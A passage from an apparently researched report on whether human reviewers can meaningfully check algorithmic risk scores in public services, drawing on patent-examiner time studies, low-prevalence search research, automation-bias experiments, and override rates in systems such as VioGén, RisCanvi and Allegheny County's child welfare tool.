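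An institution that starts with twice the capacity it needs and whose load grows by 30% a year will run out of slack in 2.6 years if it doesn't hire. If it adds a tenth of its original capacity every year, the slack lasts 3.9 years. Naito calculates that even a permanent 95% cut in the load would add only 11.4 years at that growth rate. Slowing the growth works better, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

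However, Naito limits this argument to institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices and scientific journals, where generative AI has made it easy to produce submissions. It doesn't cover a medical team with a fixed caseload, where Naito accepts that hiring may keep pace. A public register is much more like that caseload, because the number of people on it changes slowly and nobody can use AI to add thousands more. The growth argument is therefore no reason to expect that a public body that can cope today will be overwhelmed in a few years. The invented office can't cope because its load is already 28 times its capacity.

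But the public body can raise V on its own. If the office scored people weekly instead of monthly, full review would take about 2,400 reviewers. A second model for a different outcome would double that number. An extra run of the software costs very little, so an office can produce predictions much faster than it can hire people to check them.

### More reviewers or a better model?

An office that misses 2,200 true cases could hire more reviewers or pay for a model that ranks people more accurately. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares these options for programmes that look for the people in greatest need. It judges a programme by its recall, the share of those people that the programme screens.

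Their main tool is the prediction-access ratio. This is the gain in recall from screening slightly more people, divided by the gain from an equally small improvement in R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. If the ratio is above 1, an extra point of screening capacity raises recall more than an extra point of R². The ratio doesn't include costs, so a ratio of 2 means that adding capacity is more cost-effective as long as a point of it costs less than twice as much as a point of R².

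Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues first studied a simplified population in which outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves. In this population, the ratio is at least 1 when the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation, between 3% and 50% of people are in need, and the programme can screen no more people than are in need. The ratio can become very large when capacity is very small compared with need. Improving prediction helps more than screening more people when the model explains almost none of the variation, because any improvement helps, or almost all of it, because only the last mistakes remain.

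They then tested the idea on German records covering about 275,000 jobseekers. A model predicted how long each person would stay unemployed, and it explained 15% of the variation, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year. Screening the tenth of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells found 28% of these long-term cases, and screening the top quarter found 56%. To find three-quarters of them, an employment office would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers. If the predictions were perfect, screening 15% would be enough to find every long-term case.

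A simpler model, a decision tree that fits on a sheet of paper, did nearly as well. The share of cases it found was 1% to 8% lower. An office could make up the difference by screening somewhat more people, and its staff could follow how the tree reaches its predictions.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to human review. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm, which is reasonable for job support but not for a fraud inquiry. Their measure also counts a person in need as found once the programme screens them, so an office that spent only 43 seconds on each person would still score 100%.

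The invented office lies outside the range of their result, because its base rate is 2% and it can already review 3.6% of the register. It would have to use its own data to compare hiring more reviewers with improving the model. If 20 more reviewers took on the next 7,200 people in the ranking, and 10% of those were true cases, the office would find 720 more cases. The original team would also find 720 more if a better model raised precision among the top 7,200 from 25% to 35%. The office would pay the extra reviewers every month, but it might pay much of the model's cost only once.

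A follow-up study shows how much the answer depends on a programme's goal. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) simulated cash payments to poor households in Ethiopia, using survey data on 4,694 households. Measured by the number of poor households reached, a small increase in capacity did far more good than a small increase in data collection. But capacity also cost about eight times as much per household, so a typical programme already had the balance about right. When the researchers gave more weight to reaching the very poorest, the programme did better to spend much of its early budget on data. The 2025 result is therefore a good reason to price extra reviewers before buying a more complex model, but it isn't enough to decide between them.

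### Could the agency just hire?

One obvious response to a shortage of reviewers is to recruit more. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has done this on a large scale for its Targeted Case Review programme, which checks existing claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The reviewers check claims rather than risk scores, but the programme shows what it takes to build a large review team.

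In 2022 the department planned a team of 2,000, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). It later raised the target to the equivalent of 5,930 full-time reviewers, some of them working for a contractor. DWP (2025) reports that it recruited 2,500 of these between July 2024 and February 2025. The team completed 24,180 reviews in 2022–23 and 923,630 in 2024–25, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), and the number of incorrect claims it found each year rose from 7,630 to 187,800. A determined agency can therefore hire thousands of productive reviewers within a few years.

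The share of reviewed claims that were incorrect fell over the same period, from 32% to 24% and then 20%. That was lower than the department had expected, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. A likely reason is that a larger team also reviews less suspicious claims. But the overpayment rate for Universal Credit was also falling, so there may have been fewer errors to find.

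The DWP figures also suggest that 20 minutes is a low allowance. The team grew from about 3,400 to 5,930 people during 2024–25, which means roughly 160 to 270 reviews per person over the year. If each reviewer had 120 hours a month, as in the invented office, a review took between five and nine hours of staff time, including training and other overheads. At that pace, reviewing 200,000 people a month would take roughly 9,000 to 15,000 reviewers. The department's entire fraud, error and debt operation had about 13,600 staff in March 2025.

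The department has continued to recruit, and in September 2026 a minister listed up to 3,000 additional counter-fraud staff among its investments, in a written answer (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). But the department still has to choose which claims to look at. It is testing an AI model to pick them and says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

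The National Audit Office, the country's public auditor, doubts that more checking could remove nearly all the errors at a reasonable cost. Its *Report on Accounts* (2026) says resources for reducing fraud and error are finite, and that a rate below 1% is unfeasible under the current benefits system and unlikely without a fundamental redesign or much more intensive and costly controls. Universal Credit's overpayment rate was 8.5% in 2025–26.

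In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) raises a more basic objection to hiring. If there were enough workers to review every decision so faithfully that they could justify it as their own, they could have made the decisions without the automation. This is persuasive for the 556 reviewers, because an office that could afford them could have them assess everyone directly, and would have to explain what the scores add. It is less persuasive for a team that reviews only part of a register, because the team uses the scores to choose which cases to spend its limited time on. Hiring 20 more reviewers for the invented office would be worthwhile if they found 720 more true cases, even though it would raise coverage only to 7.2%.

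### Could reviewers check only the scores that changed?

Most people's circumstances change little in a month, so reviewing the same person twelve times a year seems wasteful. The office could review everyone once, then only people whose scores had changed. On a fixed register, this would permanently reduce the workload, unlike the one-off cuts in Naito's analysis, which growth eventually cancels out.

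How much work reviewing only changed scores saves depends on how often scores change, which will differ between models. The invented office can keep up only if no more than 3.6% of scores change enough to need review each month. If 10% did, it would have 20,000 cases to review and need 56 reviewers. The office could define "changed" more narrowly, for example as crossing the threshold for action, but it would then be choosing the definition to suit the number of reviewers it has.

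Reviewing everyone once would also take the existing team nearly 28 months at 7,200 cases a month, leaving no time to review any scores that changed in the meantime. An update to the model could then change most of the scores at once, and the office would have to start again.

A stable score can also be wrong. If a patient's record lacks a diagnosis, the score may stay too low every month. A person's life can change without the data changing, as when someone loses the relative who cared for them. A reviewer who waits for the score to move will miss both cases. The rule is most useful where someone has already reviewed the person thoroughly and the data would pick up any change that matters.

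## What happens to review when there is little time per case?

When reviewers have less time, they search less and more often choose the answer that takes the least work. The clearest evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, which gives its examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them. Laboratory experiments on AI advice have found similar but smaller effects. Psychologists have also found that people overlook rare things even without time pressure, which matters for public bodies because they often look for rare outcomes.

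### Patent examiners with fewer hours

A patent examiner's job resembles a deep review of a risk score. The examiner opens a file, looks for evidence that could change the outcome, and makes a consequential decision within a time limit that managers set. The examiner must judge whether an invention is new and more than an obvious step from earlier work, known as prior art.

Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through nearly 1.16 million applications, most of them decided between 2002 and 2012. An examiner spends 19 hours on an average application, but the time allotted depends on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion reduces it by 10% to 15%. In artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. In compound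 tools, one of the simplest fields, examiners at those grades get 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

Examiners' decisions changed after a promotion. If experienced examiners worked faster by just the right amount, their decisions would have stayed the same and this policy would do no harm.

| Measure | Average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 | Change after separating out experience |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applications granted | 68% | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |
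| Share of rejections based on obviousness | 45% | −5.0 points | −4.6 points |
| Share of cited prior art that the examiner found | 55% | −5.1 points | −2.0 points |
| US patents also granted in both Europe and Japan | 44% | – | −7.0 points |

Obviousness rejections take the most time because the examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents. The share of prior art that the examiner found, rather than the applicant, is a rough measure of how hard the examiner searched.

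The last row shows a test of patent quality. Nobody could check the validity of every patent, so Frakes and Wasserman compared about 172,000 US patents with the decisions on the same inventions in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. Those offices were less likely to agree with the US decision when the US examiner had less time, so the extra patents were probably weaker than average. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as a GS-7, the US office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

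### Is time really the cause?

Promoted examiners are also paid more, tend to have more experience, and sometimes have looser supervision, any of which could make them more lenient. Frakes and Wasserman compared examiners with themselves at earlier grades, so the results do not simply reflect lenient people winning promotion. Supervisors also assign applications roughly at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have received better inventions.

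The timing helps to rule out pay and experience as causes of examiners' leniency. An examiner's grant rate jumps at each promotion and eventually drifts down during the years at that grade, while pay and experience keep rising. If either made examiners more lenient, the grant rate should keep rising between promotions.

Looser supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation for the rise in grant rates. Examiners gain formal authority to sign off their own work only at the top two promotions. Grant rates rose at earlier promotions too, but supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks by then. Frakes and Wasserman accept this possibility but point out that the fall in rejections was concentrated in those for obviousness, which take the most time. An examiner who was slacking because of looser supervision would have had less reason to cut back on these in particular.

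*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), a later study of drug patents, strengthens the evidence that time matters. It uses the exact date of each examiner's promotion to compare decisions on secondary patents in the year before and the year after. These patents cover features such as a drug's dose or the way a patient takes it. After a promotion, the share of these patents that the European office also allowed fell by 9.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 86%. The share had been roughly flat before the promotion. It dropped immediately, stayed low for several quarters and then recovered, so examiners may eventually adapt to having less time.

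For patents on a drug's active ingredient, the fall was only 2.3 points and could have been due to chance. Examiners can search for a chemical structure fairly easily, so they probably have time to spare on these applications. If reviews of risk scores follow the same pattern, a public body that cuts the time for every review by a tenth may do no harm in simple cases but a lot in difficult ones.

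In February 2010 the US patent office gave examiners of every grade two more hours per application. The European office then allowed more of the secondary drug patents they granted, but not more of their patents on active ingredients. Since the extra time did not depend on promotion, neither pay nor seniority can easily explain the increase.

### Which mistakes do hurried reviewers make?

US law presumes that an invention deserves a patent. An examiner has to grant the patent unless they can find and explain a reason to refuse, and a grant needs almost no justification. Lack of time therefore pushed decisions towards approval.

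Reviewers of risk scores may have a different easy option. If a fraud team must write a justification to clear a flagged person but can confirm a flag with one click, the patent results suggest that a hurried team would confirm too many flags. In a GP practice, ordering a blood test and ringing the patient takes longer than choosing "No Action Needed", so hurried staff might dismiss too many alerts. A public body can reasonably guess which way its reviewers will err by timing how long each answer takes to record.

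A reviewer in a hurry may override a score simply because agreeing with it would create more work, so haste may not always make people defer to the machine.

### Rare cases are easier to miss

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022). Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

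It also seems to affect experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the scans the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. But doctors would presumably take more care over what seems to be a real patient, which would make the difference in miss rates smaller.

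People may miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them from everything else, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. Professionals showed the effect about as much as novices did. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

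Searchers also give up sooner when targets are rare, according to research that Kunar reviews. Their attention may drift too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

More time would not fully solve the problem. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between tasks with and without a time limit, and people miss rare targets even when they can look for as long as they like. Reviewers given 20 minutes per case instead of five may still overlook the unusual ones.

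For a population-scale model, the size of the effect depends on which cases reach the reviewers. In the invented office, an average of one in four of the highest-scoring files is a true case, so the effect should be milder for a reviewer working through those files than for one reading the whole register. It may be much stronger for very rare outcomes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for 78 kinds of illegal item in a game found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

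If the reviewer's job is to catch the model's mistakes, the reviewer is looking for something rare. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and reviewers may then miss a larger share of those that remain. An organisation that improves its model should not assume that human review still works as well as before.

The 30% figure may not apply to a benefits office, because nearly all this research is about finding objects in images, not judging case files. Caseworkers also seldom find out quickly whether they were right about a family or a claimant, and Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when participants got this feedback after every image. In some tasks where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the opposite happened, and people stretched a category to include more borderline items as it became rarer. Some caseworkers might therefore come to see danger in ordinary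 cases instead of overlooking it in unusual ones.

### What do people do with a risk score?

Seeing a score changes the task, because the reviewer starts with an answer. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, describes a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen. Participants read short descriptions of criminal defendants, each with a risk score as a percentage, and gave their own estimates. The set-up imitated COMPAS, a tool that some US judges consult when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

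Participants who saw the score departed from it in ways that made their predictions less accurate than the score alone. They could not judge how well they or the algorithm were doing. They were also biased against certain kinds of defendant, which amplified the bias already in the score.

Professionals can have similar difficulties. Barot describes a study in which psychiatric clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients, and only some of the clinicians saw recommendations from a machine-learning system. Both groups did about equally well, and both did worse than the system alone. When the system was wrong, clinicians who saw its recommendation did worse than those who did not. In another study, doctors assessed diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or a person, although people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI.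 Bad advice still made their diagnoses worse, whichever label it carried.

This last result suggests that some of what looks like automation bias is a general tendency to follow advice, especially among people who have not yet formed their own view. People can also trust algorithms too little. In forecasting experiments that Barot cites, participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes chose human forecasts instead, even though these had up to twice the error rate.

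*Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) summarises research on decision aids, which finds fairly consistently that a person using an aid does no better than the person or the aid alone, whichever is better. People with little expertise can do worse with an aid than the aid does alone. This is a problem for the common argument that a reviewer improves a statistical prediction by adding judgement. The finding applies less to a reviewer who brings in new information, for example by ringing the patient, because most experiments give the person and the aid the same or nearly the same facts.

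In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies require. Green also argues that the policies give public bodies false confidence in faulty tools. The experiments support doubts about reliability, but they provide less evidence about reviews that include a conversation with the person concerned, which few laboratory tasks allow.

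### Adding a time limit

Several recent experiments vary time pressure. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 participants estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with advice from an AI, both with and without time pressure. A measure of how much they relied on the advice rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant increase. Their average confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 without time pressure and 3.63 with it. If reviewers at work respond similarly, asking them whether they feel rushed into agreeing with a model may not reveal much.

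*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) also found that time pressure slightly lowered accuracy. Participants became worse at rejecting bad advice, and worse at taking good advice when their own first answer was wrong. The study attributes the drop to rushing. Deference alone would not produce this pattern, because people who followed the AI more often would also benefit from its good advice.

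*Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as evidence that time pressure increases reliance on outside tools, and calls that evidence robust. The direction looks fairly consistent, but the effects in the two 2024 experiments were small, and neither experiment compared times as far apart as the 43 seconds and 20 minutes in the invented office. Barot reports that people follow an algorithm closely when they have very little time to think, so the effect may be larger when time is extremely short.

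Spending longer on a case does not guarantee a better check. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants took longer over decisions when the stakes were higher, but they also tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong, though this was only a trend. It is still a reason to be careful about treating time logs as proof of good review, since a reviewer can spend the extra time becoming more convinced by a wrong score.

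Much of this evidence comes from volunteers in short sessions who had no power over anyone's benefits or medical care. Such studies can detect a tendency to rely on advice, but they cannot show how a caseworker behaves after two years with a tool that is usually right, or under a manager who counts closed files. The patent research covers a decade of real decisions by professional staff, but those decisions did not involve risk scores. The argument that heavy caseloads weaken review of risk scores therefore depends on combining the two kinds of study. It is a good argument, because people in both checked less well when time was short, but a public body cannot use it to calculate its own error rate.

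### Can a better task protect reviewers?

A promising change is to make reviewers form a view before they see the machine's answer. Kunar tested this on untrained participants who looked for cancers in mammograms while software marked suspicious areas, some of them wrongly. Participants missed fewer cancers when they searched each image before seeing the marks than when they saw both together, and they raised no more false alarms. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* also notes that over-reliance is strongest when the marks appear at the start. The order matters most when the software fails, because people then miss more cancers than they would with no software, according to *The message matters*.

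The second look has to be compulsory. When Kunar let participants choose whether to see the software's marks, they did so for only 34% of images. Promising a second look may also make the first less thorough. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people searched less of the image the first time when they knew that the software's marks would follow.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see its risk score takes a lot of time when the material is a case file, because each review must last at least as long as it takes to understand the record. Hiding the score also achieves little if everyone in the queue has a high one, because the reviewer already knows why the file is there. Managers could mix in some people with low scores, but reviewing them would take time from the flagged cases.

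Explanations have had mixed results. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, generative AI explanations led to more accurate decisions than either no explanation or LIME, a standard technique that highlights the inputs behind a prediction, but time pressure still harmed decisions. The psychiatric clinicians in Barot's review saw a brief justification beside each recommendation, and wrong recommendations misled them anyway. Explanations also take time to read, which hurried reviewers lack. Warning reviewers that the software makes mistakes takes less time. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports a benefit from such a warning, and giving it during training would add no time per case.

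Requiring reviewers to write reasons only when they override the score could backfire, because agreeing would be quicker. Patent examiners have to justify a refusal but hardly need to justify a grant, and they grant more when time is short. Requiring reasons for both decisions would remove this incentive to agree, but two minutes of writing would take up a tenth of a 20-minute review, and staff could paste in the same sentence every time. The patent evidence supports treating both decisions alike, but it does not test whether writing reasons makes people think harder.

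Researchers have tried many ways to stop people missing rare targets, with little success, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect "particularly stubborn". *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was short bursts in which targets were common and participants received feedback, but it also produced more false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite a study in which forced delays did help, and Kunar found that a second reader reduced misses. A second reader roughly doubles the staff time, so this isn't feasible for an office that lacks the time to read each file properly once.

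Misleading feedback can also increase detections. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which researchers exaggerated how many cancers participants had missed, and participants then became too ready to report one. A public body could hardly deceive its staff this way, and if it did, the extra detections would come with more false accusations or needless appointments.

Rotation and breaks are easier to defend. If reviewers miss rare cases because their minds wander, as Dewis and colleagues argue, then shorter sessions and more varied work should help. That is a reasonable guess, but their experiment compared rare and common targets and did not test breaks. A ten-minute break every two hours would take about 8% of reviewing time, or less than two minutes per 20-minute case.

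More time is the remedy with the best evidence from real work. The two extra hours that the patent office gave examiners were about a tenth of an average review, and the quality of secondary drug patents rose afterwards. Frakes and Wasserman also estimated the effect of giving examiners 50% more time on these patents, and found that the savings on later lawsuits alone would exceed the added cost to the office. That result does not apply directly to public services, because a wrong decision about a benefit claim rarely leads to expensive litigation, and the claimant bears much of the harm.

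A cap on cases per hour is one way to protect review time. But if managers introduce it without raising the threshold or hiring more reviewers, the cases above the cap will join a queue, and the pressure to hurry will return.

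## Do reviewers correct the scores in working systems?

Staff at Allegheny County's child abuse hotline often overrode their model's scores, and did so more often when the scores were wrong. In three European systems, staff accepted about 95% or more of the results. That could mean careless review or a good model, and the override rate alone cannot distinguish between them. The hotline staff also had a large advantage because someone had just contacted them about the family, which gave them information the model lacked.

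### Three systems where staff rarely disagree

Every Polish job centre had to use a computerised profiling tool between 2014 and 2019 (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska 2020, *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*). The tool sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which held 2%, 65% and 33% of them (Niklas, *Profiling von Arbeitslosen*). *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the last group, classed as lacking "employment potential", could not join most job programmes.

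Clerks could change an unemployed person's profile but did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to *Poland*, by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that investigates automated decisions. They lacked time and feared repercussions from their supervisors, reasons unrelated to whether the profile was right. Some offices treated the computer's answer as final, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted the decision to suit the person.

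The reform was also partly intended to keep the override rate low. Under the earlier system, clerks worked from broad legal categories such as youth or long-term unemployment. Critics said this gave clerks too much discretion and let them favour people who would easily find work anyway.

Spanish police use a tool called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. They have used it since 2007, in at least six million cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish inmates not to be automatically monitored in fear of AI Act*. An officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions, and the software estimates the risk of another attack. The result sets the woman's level of protection, from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. Officers can raise the score, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases,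 according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, who told police in Madrid in 2022 that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and her husband later killed her. One case cannot show how often officers should override the tool, but it shows that a life can depend on whether they do.

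Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate risks such as reoffending and violence inside prison, and the results inform decisions about parole, temporary release and transfers. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that staff interview each prisoner at least every six months and enter their findings into the software, which returns a low, medium or high risk level. About 750 people work with the tool every day, including 100 validators who decide whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. A Catalan justice official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators agreed with the tool "in 95% of cases, if not more".

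That figure covers only the assessments that staff complete. Of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 79% had no valid assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). Either staff had not yet done one, or it had expired after six months.

### How to read an override rate

Suppose reviewers look at 1,000 recommendations and override 50. Their override rate is 5%, close to the Spanish and Catalan figures. These invented examples all fit it:

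| | Wrong before review | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good model, careful reviewers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker model, cautious reviewers | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Weaker model, random overrides | 200 | 10 | 40 | 230 |

Review removes every error in the first example, but in the last it leaves more errors than the model would have made alone. The override rate is the same in both. It equals eh + (1 − e)f, where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, h is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and f is the share of right ones that they override. Different values of e, h and f can give the same rate, so an agency that knows only the rate cannot work out all three. If each case has two possible answers and all errors matter equally, review reduces the number of errors only when more than half of the overrides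 are right.

The rate at which validators change results limits how many errors they can correct. A 2014 report found that RisCanvi gave a medium or high rating to 77% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend, and a low rating to 57% of those who did not. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures imply that the tool would give a medium or high rating to about 47 prisoners in 100, of whom only about eight would reoffend. If validators change at most five results in 100, they can lower the ratings of no more than five of the 38 or so who would not reoffend.

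Those 38 ratings may have been correct, because many people at medium risk never reoffend. The tool has also changed since 2014. But it is hard to argue that validators remove most of its false alarms.

More data would help distinguish rubber-stamping from justified agreement. An agency could have an experienced colleague assess some accepted and some overridden cases without seeing the scores. It could ask reviewers to record their own view before seeing the score, which would show how often the score changes their minds. It could also compare the same reviewers on busy and quiet days. If they override scores less often on busy days even though the cases are similar, some of their agreement comes from workload.

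*Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas' external audit of the Spanish system, repeats the 95% figure and concludes that the decision is in effect left to the algorithm. According to the audit's findings in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the risk level less often when they feel overworked. The auditors did not have a representative sample, so this finding is suggestive at best, but it is more informative than the 95% figure.

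Later outcomes are limited evidence of whether a reviewer's decision was right, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other decision. If an officer raises a woman's risk level and no attack follows, the officer may have been wrong, or the extra protection may have worked.

Override rates can also miss corrections that staff make earlier. The officer who reviews a VioGén result has usually just answered the questions that produced it. An officer who expected the score to be too low could answer a doubtful question differently, and the change would not count as an override. To detect such changes, an agency would have to record edits to the answers as well as to the result.

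Reviewers may have good reason to agree with the scores in some of these systems. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the Catalan tool, finds it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials. If officials would be stricter without it, their 95% agreement with it suggests that it influences them, though not necessarily for the worse. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early stages, told ABC News that experienced officers tend to trust it and that it reduces bias in personal judgement.

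Critics conclude the opposite. *El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of VioGén and RisCanvi, finds that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice. The case for this view is strongest in Poland, where clerks said they agreed out of fear and lack of time. It is weaker in Spain and weakest in Catalonia, where no one has reported why validators agree.

### A software fault in Allegheny County

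The best test of whether reviewers notice wrong scores was unplanned. When Allegheny County introduced its screening tool in August 2016, a fault gave the model some incorrect inputs, often a zero where a family had a history. Staff saw scores from 1 to 20. Most were right or nearly right, but some were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores staff saw with those the model would have given with correct inputs.

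The test compares families for whom staff saw the same score, split by whether that score was right. If staff followed the score blindly, they would investigate both groups equally often. But when the score they saw was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others.

The extra investigations also seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated families in that range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

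Staff did less well with scores that were too high. A family got a "mandatory" label if the model scored a child's risk of entering foster care at 18 or more, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They overrode wrong labels more often than labels overall, but still investigated 57% of the families who had the label only because of the fault, compared with 66% of all families with the label. Below the top scores, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones.

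Staff used the tool's score without relying on it completely. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but they chose different families. Among families whose correct score would earn a mandatory label, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%.

The study counts a score as "wrong" only if it differed from the one the model would have given with the right data. It shows that staff could make up for faulty inputs, but not that they could spot families whose risk a properly working model had scored too high or too low.

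Staff could reach sensible decisions without noticing that anything was wrong with the scores, because they had the caller's account and could look up the correct records in another system. Good decisions on individual cases therefore do not guarantee that anyone will report a fault in the system. This fault affected scores until late 2017. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have discovered it if the screen had shown the inputs, but might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the records.

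De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that several conditions helped: staff could see the original records, had time to read them, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The last advantage may fade as new staff join. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a later study of the same hotline, found that senior staff investigated more reports than junior and temporary staff when the scores and families were similar. It also indicates that less experienced staff follow the score more closely.

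Researchers had a similar test in Maryland, where people had made errors in the sentencing recommendations given to judges. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but often followed those that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. Allegheny's staff were better at catching scores that were too low. Reviewers who catch one type of error may therefore miss the opposite type, even in the same job.

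### Do overrides make decisions fairer?

A model trained on official records can treat groups differently because the authorities have watched some more closely than others. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked whether Allegheny's staff reduced or increased such differences. They compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every family that scored 15 or more.

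Their original paper put the gap between Black and white children at 20 percentage points under the automatic policy and 9 points under the staff's decisions. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, recalculated the figures:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
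|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Staff using the tool had a much smaller gap than the tool alone would have had, but almost the same gap as before it was introduced. Human review seems to have prevented an increase in disparity that full automation might have caused, but done little to reduce the existing disparity.

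The size of the gap also depends on the cut-off. In the original analysis, a cut-off of 15 produced the second-largest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20, although staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off in that range. A smaller gap does not prove the decisions were better, because the two groups of children may differ in how much help they need.

The researchers could not settle which decisions were more accurate. In their first analysis, the tool was more accurate than the staff, at 51.0% to 46.5%. With corrected data, the staff scored 50.4% and the tool 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any clear conclusion. The accuracy measure counted an investigation as correct if the child later went into foster care or someone soon reported the family again. Staff said they were trying to judge something else, such as whether the child was safe now.

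Interviews and observation of 13 staff in 2021 help explain the overrides. One caseworker wanted to close a report with the top score of 20 because the family's child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. Another considered a score of 11 low but recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, truancy and dental problems. Staff also complained that families who used public services scored too high because the county had more records on them, while families who paid for private therapy scored too low.

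These are mostly good reasons, because they rest on facts the model did not have or on a known weakness in its data. Staff also discussed difficult reports with each other, and a supervisor read every report before making the final decision. Cheng and colleagues, counting by child and using corrected scores, found that supervisors declined to investigate 21% of the children with a mandatory label, a far higher override rate than in the European systems.

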